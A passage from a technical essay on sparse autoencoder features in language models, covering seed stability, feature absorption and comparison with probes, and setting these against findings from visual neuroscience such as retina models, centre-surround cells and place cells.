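The SAEs in the third column are only partly random. Their directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which left up to 36% of their squared length free to point elsewhere. A direction could therefore have a cosine of 0.6 with a meaningful one, nearly 30 times the 0.02 or so that is typical of two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. When the directions could not move at all, the scores in the table were clearly lower.

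These results still weaken a common defence of SAE features, that changing them changes what the model does. In the causal editing test, researchers try to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about Paris. They train a mask that selects which feature strengths to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The mask can select many features, so a successful edit shows that the layer contains usable information about countries, but not that any one feature stands for "country". The edits to Othello-GPT's board and Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count are safer evidence, because they did not require an SAE.

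Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. So an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its features are wrong. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a rejection of SAEs.

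### Different seeds, different features

If a dictionary described the network's own features, retraining the SAE from a different random starting point, or seed, should produce the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

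By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 units trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two with about 131,000 units trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of each SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many unshared features were easy to interpret. For example, one SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, with a label score of 0.865, but the feature matched to it in the other SAE was almost perpendicular.

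In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, changing only the seed, and measured how often each feature of one SAE had a close match in the others. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them. About 52% of features were stable, with matches in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, with matches in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who used other models, larger dictionaries and a stricter matching rule.

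The unstable features also mattered less to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, because the unstable ones were active less often, but removing the stable ones still did much more damage to both. Labels mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones.

The sparsity rule affects stability too. With an L1 penalty, only 0.3% of features were unstable, but the SAE explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK.

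### Agreement about subspaces

Two SAEs can have no matching directions and still span the same part of activation space. For example, if we rotate the three arrows from the first section, which lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, by 60 degrees, each new arrow is 60 degrees from the nearest old one. The cosine between them is 0.5, so none would match at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets span the same plane.

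Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2, where the unstable features of one SAE spanned nearly the same space as those of another. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in one plane. The other 80 features recurred almost every time, while the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

This is a good reply to the claim that unstable features are just noise, but Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way. The unstable features in GPT-2 also effectively spread over about 450 to 500 of its 768 dimensions, so they are not confined to a few small planes. Where this explanation does apply, we can trust that information lies in a subspace, but not the label or timing of any single unit within it.

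Stability also distinguished a trained network from a random one, which label scores had failed to do. In SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2, few features were stable, although feature labels could still score well. Stability is therefore better evidence than a label score that a feature reflects something the network has learned, but it is not proof. All the SAEs were trained with the same loss function, which could produce the same error in each of them.

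### More data

Some disagreement might come from too little training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* used Paulo and Belrose's matching rule to compare SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million.

| Activations used | BatchTopK features shared with the reference | ReLU features shared with the reference |
|---|---|---|
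| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was close to the reference much earlier, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the features have settled. The SAEs also probably started from the same random weights, which may explain part of the agreement in the table. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matching features have the same index number in both SAEs, which is very unlikely by chance among thousands of units.

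More training data also makes features more stable across random seeds, up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

### A feature for S that misses "short"

Feature splitting and feature absorption are faults that more data and new seeds may not reveal. Splitting is often harmless. For example, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with one unit for tokens beginning with "L" and another for those beginning with "l", which together still cover the general feature of beginning with that letter.

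Absorption makes a unit miss some inputs that have the feature it seems to detect. In another SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a unit that seemed to detect tokens beginning with S, but it did not fire on "short". A unit for the word "short" fired instead. That unit's direction had only about a fifth of the S unit's alignment with the "starts with S" direction, but the unit fired about five times as strongly, so it added about as much "starts with S" to the reconstruction as the S unit usually did.

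To test whether the model used the S information in the "short" unit, the researchers asked it to name the first letter of "short". Removing the unit greatly reduced the model's preference for S, but removing it had little effect if they first took the S component out of the unit's direction. The model was therefore still using the information that "short" begins with S, even though the S unit was off.

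Absorption can make a lasting state look intermittent in the same way. Suppose the residual stream contains "German" at strength 1 on every token of "Der Hund sah die Katze" (the dog saw the cat), and "definite article" at strength 1 on "Der" and "die". An SAE could learn a "German article" unit whose direction lies halfway between the two, and its German unit could then stay off on "Der" and "die".

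| Token | German unit | "German article" unit | German in the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Der | 0 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Hund | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| sah | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| die | 0 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Katze | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The German unit turns on twice in five tokens, although the language never changes. The last column adds up what every active unit contributes along the German direction $g$:

$$\sum_i a_i\,(d_i \cdot g)$$

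The "German article" unit contributes 1.41 × 0.71 = 1, which fills the gaps. Anyone who finds an intermittent feature should do this sum, or take the dot product of the activation itself with $g$, before concluding that the network represents a series of changes. The direction $g$ can come from a linear probe.

Because of absorption, an inactive unit is weak evidence that a condition is absent. An active unit is often more reliable evidence that the condition is present. Chanin and colleagues found that in SAEs with few active units, first-letter features tended to be right when they fired but to miss many cases.

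### Does absorption go away?

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity wasn't enough to prevent it. Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 units on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one activation. They looked for general and specific features in three labelled hierarchies: word beginnings, places and species. On average, features at every level were easiest to find in SAEs of the two largest sizes.

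A feature for words beginning with "a" became harder to find as the SAEs grew, then easier again in the largest ones. This difficulty disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same sparsity budget as the largest, which suggests that the tight budget had caused it.

The two groups make different assumptions about feature strengths. In Chanin and colleagues' artificial example, every active feature has strength 1, so a single unit can exactly replace a general feature and a specific one. If the two strengths vary separately, no single direction can reproduce both, and the SAE reconstructs its input better by keeping the general unit on. Peng and colleagues assume that the strengths vary enough for this to happen. They also measure average accuracy, which can rise even if a feature still has gaps.

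Changing the training objective can help too. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, and SAEs that link neighbouring tokens drop the assumption that feature strengths are independent over time. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many seeds, initialized new SAEs with those that recurred most, and trained them briefly. These SAEs had more stable features and reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones. Each change removes one known fault, but measuring stability won't expose an absorption error that occurs with every seed.

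### Features that persist across dictionaries

Peng and colleagues also provide the best recent evidence that many SAE features reflect more than the particular SAE that found them. About 70% of the feature directions in their 4,096-unit SAEs had a close match in each of the five larger sizes, so larger SAEs keep most of these features rather than replacing them with narrower ones.

They then trained SAEs on different collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between any two collections, 26% to 59% of the SAE directions matched. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, at most 15% matched, and usually close to none.

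The training text therefore strongly influences which features an SAE finds, but many of the directions don't depend on one particular collection. This fits the theory, which predicts that an SAE recovers the most common features in its data first. It also partly answers the forum post, whose author accepts that an SAE may miss a feature that is rare in its data but objects if it produces one that isn't in the network. But an embedding model produces one activation per text, so these results can't show whether a feature in a language model represents a lasting state or a brief change.

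### Simple baselines

When researchers have labelled examples of what they want to detect, a linear probe is the obvious alternative to SAE features. Chanin and colleagues compared probes for first letters with the best-matching feature in each Gemma Scope SAE, and no SAE matched the probes' average performance. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared SAE features with simpler methods on a much larger set of probing tasks, and later critics cite it as a reason to doubt that SAEs outperform supervised baselines.

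*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined these tests and found that the most reliable was a version of probing based on earlier work, with 113 datasets. On one Gemma Scope SAE, probes averaged 76% accuracy when limited to one unit and 80% when limited to five. SAEs therefore often concentrate a concept in a few units, even if those units aren't the best way to detect it.

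The standard probing test uses only five datasets and is much noisier than the larger test. Chanin calculated that two single-unit scores from one run each must differ by at least 0.035 to be reliably different, compared with 0.004 on the larger test. Korznikov and colleagues' main probing scores, 0.72 for fully trained SAEs and 0.69 for a partly random baseline, differ by only 0.03, so they are weak evidence either way about whether full training helps.

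Two other tests, which remove units and measure the effect on probes, failed more seriously. In some settings, their scores fell as the SAE trained, so a nearly untrained SAE would score higher than a finished one. Even the better tests mostly couldn't tell similar SAEs apart. When Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, only seven of 34 metrics clearly distinguished them, and four of those seven were reconstruction metrics.

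SAEs are most useful when nobody knows in advance what to look for, as with the curve that represents character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a monitor with a known target, such as toxic text, a probe is the natural first choice, and an SAE feature is worth using only if it has an advantage over the probe.

### Roles and words

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that SAE features can reflect a network's structure without being its basic parts. Simply adding up the vectors for "actor", "see" and "chef" can't distinguish "the actor will see the chef" from "the chef will see the actor". Zhang and McCoy therefore pair each word with its role in the sentence:

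$$h \approx W\,\text{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here $f_i$ is a vector for a word and $r_i$ is a vector for its role. The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of $f_i$ by every entry of $r_i$, and $\text{vec}$ lists the results in a single vector. The matrix $W$ and offset $b$ map that vector to an activation.

For example, let "actor" be (1, 2), "chef" be (3, 1), the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role be (0, 1). If we ignore the verb, "the actor sees the chef" becomes (1, 2, 3, 1) and "the chef sees the actor" becomes (3, 1, 1, 2). Adding the word vectors without roles would give (4, 3) for both sentences.

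Zhang and McCoy tested this on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. They fitted the formula to three language models and three embedding models, then used it to calculate an SAE's weights, with one unit for each pairing of a word and a role. The 159 units are calculated from only 82 word vectors and three role vectors. The calculated SAEs had an average $R^2$ of 0.96, slightly below that of trained ones, but their units matched the intended pairings better than the units of ordinary TopK SAEs.

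The high $R^2$ somewhat overstates the formula's success, because an SAE computes its feature strengths from the same activation it reconstructs. Given only the words and roles, the formula explained over 90% of the variance in the embedding models but as little as about 60% in some language models.

The causal test is stronger. Researchers often replace an activation from one sentence with the matching activation from another and see how the model's answer changes. Zhang and McCoy instead used the formula to calculate the difference that a new subject should make. The calculated change affected the answer almost exactly as the usual replacement did, with correlations above 0.999 across layers and token positions in all three language models.

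A unit for "actor as subject" would then belong to the network in one sense, since it matches a combination that the network represents. But the network could build that combination from a word vector it also uses for "actor as object", whereas an SAE treats the two as unrelated units. The SAE tests on language models used activations from the full stop, after the model had processed all the words in the sentence. Such a unit therefore encodes who did what earlier in the sentence, which is closer to a state than to a change at the current token. Roles in ordinary text are far more varied, and researchers would have to identify them before applying the formula there.

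## How far the comparison with vision carries over

Sparse coding and predictive coding both came to interpretability from research on vision. Findings about ganglion cells and V1 neurons are also evidence about language models if visual systems and language models develop similar features for the same reasons. If the reasons differ, a resemblance may be little help in deciding whether a feature encodes a state, a change or a sharp boundary.

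### Detectors in image networks

Animal vision most closely resembles networks that also process images. The curve detectors that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1, an image classifier, respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels and together cover the full range of orientations. Biologists had already found curve detectors in animal visual cortex.

Neuroscientists can rarely test a cell in V1 as thoroughly as researchers have tested the artificial neurons called "curve detectors". Seven kinds of evidence support that label. Some are standard in visual neuroscience, such as showing a neuron artificial curves at different angles. Others use the network's weights. Researchers worked out from the weights how the neurons detect curves, and confirmed that later neurons use the result to detect circles and spirals. They also set the weights by hand and got neurons that behaved much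 like the originals.

InceptionV1 also contains detectors that nobody had expected. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and a smooth area on the other, such as a hummingbird's feathers against a blurred background. The network builds them from general detectors for fine and smooth patterns, with opposite weights on the two sides. Eight of the 20 neurons most strongly connected to them in the next layer help to detect boundaries. But the fifteen also respond where the texture changes within a single object, so "object boundary" would be the wrong label. Three other networks have similar neurons about 30% of the way through their layers.

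All of these detectors are single neurons, so an SAE's sparsity rule can't have produced them. Liv Gorton, whose work Gurnee and colleagues cite, later used SAEs to find more curve detectors in InceptionV1 that filled gaps between the known ones.

Systems that learn from natural images probably share edge and curve detectors because natural scenes are full of edges and curves. Text has no direct counterpart to an edge in brightness. InceptionV1 also processes still images, so its edge detectors respond to contrast within an image and give no information about changes over time.

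### Networks fitted to the retina

Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, trained networks to imitate a retina. They recorded salamander ganglion cells during a 50-minute sequence of natural images, which jittered as images on the retina do during small eye movements. They then trained a three-layer network to predict the cells' firing rates from the images. Its predictions were nearly as accurate as the cells' variability allowed.

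The network received no data from interneurons, the cells between the receptors and the ganglion cells, yet its inner units resembled interneurons recorded in other retinas. For each of 43 interneurons, the researchers found the most similar of the network's 16 types of inner unit. This match was typically about as close as the interneuron's best match among the other real interneurons. Picking the best of many candidates inflates both similarity scores, but comparing them is still informative.

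The researchers also tested the network on artificial stimuli. Real ganglion cells fire together when a moving bar reverses direction, and the network's did too. After a series of regular flashes, real cells fire more strongly when one flash is missing. Networks reproduced this response when trained on natural scenes but not when trained on random noise.

Both responses occur when the input departs from what recent input predicts, so they are clear examples of change features in an artificial network. However, the researchers trained this network to imitate a retina. The result shows that a few ordinary layers can compute such responses, but not whether a network trained for another purpose would learn them.

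### What produces centre-surround cells

Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, tested a possible cause directly. They trained networks to classify small greyscale photographs, without training them to imitate an eye. Each network had a two-layer "retina" followed by a "cortex" of zero to four layers of filters and two final layers that output the category. They varied the depth of the cortex and the number of channels in the retina's output, where a channel is one filter applied across the whole image. They trained ten networks for each setting.

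With 32 channels, as many as in the surrounding layers, most units at the retina's output responded to oriented edges. With four channels or fewer, these units became centre-surround, and oriented edges appeared one layer later, at the start of the cortex. Mammals have the same order. The researchers then added a second narrow layer to represent the relay between the eye and V1. It also developed centre-surround units, and oriented ones appeared only where the network widened again. (With no filter layers in the cortex at all, the retina's fields varied from run to run and were hard to interpret.)

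In a further experiment, every neuron at the retina's output could have its own filter, so only the number of neurons was limited. Centre-surround neurons still appeared and formed an ON group and an OFF group.

This is stronger evidence about causes than a resemblance alone, because the researchers changed the bottleneck while keeping the images and the task the same. It shows that a bottleneck is enough to produce centre-surround units in this kind of network, though centre-surround cells could have evolved for other reasons. Unlike the optic nerve, even the narrowest bottleneck was no narrower than its input, since its output had 1,024 values, one for each pixel.

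The depth of the cortex affected what the retina passed on. With the deepest cortex and the narrowest output, a linear function of the pixels explained about 90% of the retina's response. The researchers could reconstruct the image well from this output, but it did little to separate categories such as frogs and trucks. With a shallow cortex, the retina's response was less linear and lost more of the image, but it separated the categories better, a step that a deeper cortex could have done later.

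Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this could reconcile efficient coding with the specialised detectors in the frog's eye. Animals with less brain to devote to vision would extract useful features early, and animals with more would send the brain a faithful image. The most common ganglion cell in mice seems to detect predators overhead, while the most common type in primates is close to a linear filter. But primates and cats also have strongly nonlinear types, so species differ in their proportions of each kind.

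The same early layers, trained on the same task, can therefore detect features or pass their input on almost unchanged, depending on what comes after them. This makes it risky to infer what an early transformer layer does from what a retina does. The experiment also used only still images, so it provides evidence about edges in space but not about whether features encode states or changes over time.

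### Place cells and character counts

Gurnee and colleagues compare features in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to cells in animal brains. They liken the features that track character counts to place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. They liken the features for the number of characters left to boundary cells, which fire at particular distances from a wall. They also point out that the count features cover wider ranges at higher counts, as the brain's responses to numbers do.

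The researchers measured each feature's average strength at each count in Haiku, but they relied on earlier studies for the brain and did not directly compare the two sets of curves. The widening in Haiku is probably not an artefact of sparse coding, because probes trained to recognise individual counts showed it too.

Similar curves can still have different causes. The attention heads that count characters estimate a line's length partly from its number of tokens, at about four characters each. If each token adds an independent error, the total error grows with the square root of the length, so a count of 120 would be twice as uncertain as a count of 30. In people, it would be about four times as uncertain, because uncertainty about a number grows roughly in proportion to the number. Measuring how fast Haiku's ranges widen would show whether the resemblance extends beyond the shape of the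 curves.

If the comparison holds, it supports interpreting these features as states with gradual edges. A feature for 35 to 55 characters indicates that the count is roughly in that range, not that it has just changed, much as a place cell indicates where the animal is rather than that it has just moved.

### Straighter paths

The other likeness concerns the path that activations follow from token to token. If the path were straight, a model could predict the next activation by continuing in the same direction. Vision researchers proposed that the brain does something like this, turning the irregular path of incoming images into a straighter one. To measure straightness, let $v_k = x_{k+1} - x_k$ be the step from one activation to the next, and calculate the angle between successive steps:

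$$c_k = \arccos\left(\frac{v_{k+1}\cdot v_k}{\lVert v_{k+1}\rVert\,\lVert v_k\rVert}\right)$$

An angle of 0° means straight ahead, and 90° is a right-angle turn.

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, measured these angles in Gemma-2-27B on 600 narrative passages. The average angle fell from the first layer to the middle layers, then rose again towards the end. Shuffling the words weakened the effect. When the model was given random walks on a grid of 36 words, longer contexts led to straighter paths and better predictions. Straightness had a correlation of 0.99 with the scores of valid next words, although this came from averages at only five context lengths. When the prompt was a set of worked examples followed by a question, straightening was inconsistent and didn't track whether the model could do the task,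 which suggests that the model doesn't need straightening for every kind of prediction.

The evidence from people is much less direct. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Straightening as a Predictive Mechanism in Human Language Processing*, used fMRI recordings of two people who heard the same ten-minute story ten times. Such recordings are too noisy for measuring angles reliably, so the researchers measured how slowly the average signal in each of four brain regions changed. They fitted

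$$x_t = \varphi\, x_{t-1} + \text{noise}$$

and found that $\varphi$ tended to be higher in regions later in the language hierarchy, even when they compared parts of each region with similar noise levels. In simulations, paths with a higher $\varphi$ had smaller angles.

But a higher $\varphi$ doesn't make a path straight. For a process like this with many independent dimensions, the typical angle satisfies $\cos c = -(1-\varphi)/2$.

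| $\varphi$ | Typical angle between steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 120° |
| 0.6 | 102° |
| 0.9 | 93° |
| Approaching 1 | 90° |

Even the slowest of these paths turns by about a right angle at each step, so the direction of one step doesn't help predict the direction of the next. The value of $\varphi$ measures how long a signal persists, so the recordings are better evidence for slow signals, which we would expect from state features, than for straight paths.

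The same distinction helps interpret a finding about language models. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) reports that, at the layer where the model makes its predictions, the direction of one step is almost unrelated to the direction of the next, so each word is close to a fresh computation. This fits the loss of straightness that Hosseini and colleagues saw in late layers. The finding doesn't rule out lasting states, because a path can turn unpredictably at every token and still stay in the region of activation space for German text.

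Straightness also varies within a text. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) reports that straightening was concentrated at the last word of a sentence and that the largest steps between tokens came immediately afterwards. This makes the start of a sentence a good place to look for change features, though a large step in the whole activation could also come from many state features switching at once.

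### Limits that transformers don't share

Many explanations of the visual system begin with a physical limit, and transformers lack most of these limits or have them in another form.

Nerve impulses use energy, so a neuron saves energy by staying silent while nothing changes. A transformer normally does the same amount of arithmetic whether an activation is zero or large, and its usual training loss does not penalize activity. Barlow's main reason for expecting a code to encode changes therefore does not apply to transformers, but the case for encoding states is unaffected. Even in models of vision, the role of penalizing activity is uncertain. Karklin and Simoncelli obtained centre-surround receptive fields in 2011 from a model with noisy images and a penalty on firing. Lindsey and colleagues added noise and an activity penalty to their own network, but without a bottleneck its receptive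 fields stayed oriented.

The optic nerve has a closer counterpart in the residual stream, which also has a limited width, and superposition is a plausible response to that limit. But the nerve must send everything through the same fibres from one moment to the next, while each token in a transformer has its own full-width stream. The limit therefore favours having few features active on any one token, but gives the model only a weak reason to replace a lasting state with signals marking its start and end. It also gives no particular reason to expect edge detectors, because nearby tokens don't resemble each other the way nearby pixels do.

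A retinal cell's signal is also noisy and has only a few distinguishable levels, so subtracting a prediction helps. Subtracting what is predictable is less useful in a transformer, which repeats the same calculation on the same text apart from small rounding differences. Interference between overlapping features can still act like noise. In Haiku, the probes for character counts had a typical error of about five characters. Such interference could make it useful for a network to pull activations into stable regions. The absence of biological noise is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that features encode changes than to doubt that they have sharp boundaries.

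Text also changes over time differently from visual input. A point's recent brightness is a good guide to its current brightness, but consecutive tokens usually differ. Slower properties such as language and topic do persist, but a transformer's neurons don't become less responsive to sustained input as cortical neurons do, because they apply the same weights at every token. We therefore have less reason to expect difference signals like those in cat cortex. A feature's sudden onset is also weaker evidence that it detects a boundary, because discrete tokens can make an onset look sudden.

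The ability to look back affects how a model represents lasting states as well as changes. A ganglion cell has no access to earlier images, so its own activity or circuit has to retain any information it needs from them. A transformer can read earlier tokens through attention. Haiku seems to represent the line width only at the line break, and later tokens retrieve it from there. The width applies to the whole line, but a search for a feature that stays active along the line would miss it. So if a model needs to use a lasting condition, that is only weak evidence that it has a feature active throughout. The model also doesn't have to record a switch when it happens, because later layers can compare the tokens on either side. Models do sometimes repeat a state at every token, as Pythia-70M's German neuron shows.

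For SAE features, the most important difference is that the analyst imposes the sparsity after the language model has finished training. Olshausen and Field used nearly the same objective, but they could compare the resulting patterns, which resembled simple cells, with independent recordings of neurons. The analyst's penalty may cause the brief firing, abrupt onsets and gaps in an SAE feature's activity. This weakens the inference that the feature encodes a change or boundary, and it makes a gap poor evidence that the feature doesn't encode a state.

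### Single units and populations

Some neuroscientists reject the idea that brains compute with independent units that each have one meaning. Lubana and colleagues cite several of them, including Howard Eichenbaum, who asked in the title of a 2018 paper when it would be time to abandon feature detectors in favour of groups of cells. Recordings from many neurons at once often show curves and surfaces that can't be seen in recordings from any single cell. Lubana and colleagues argue that SAEs inherited the assumption of independent units from sparse coding, and that research on language models needs a similar change of approach.

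Part of this criticism doesn't apply to SAEs, because an SAE feature is already a direction across many neurons and so describes a pattern in a population. The objection to independence does apply to groups such as Haiku's count features, and Gurnee and colleagues call the extra effort of tracing them one by one a "complexity tax". But those features also led them to the curve, so separate features can be a useful starting point even when they are a poor final description.

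Analogies with the brain can be useful in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues call theirs imperfect but expect the two fields to benefit from working together. An analogy can suggest an experiment, but it isn't evidence for the outcome. The missing flash, for example, suggests a test that separates responses to change from responses to surprise. We could give a language model a list that alternates "red" and "blue" many times and then repeats "red" where "blue" was due. A feature for the word "red" would fire at every "red", and a feature for a change of word would fire everywhere except at the repeat. A feature for departures from prediction should fire mainly at the repeat.
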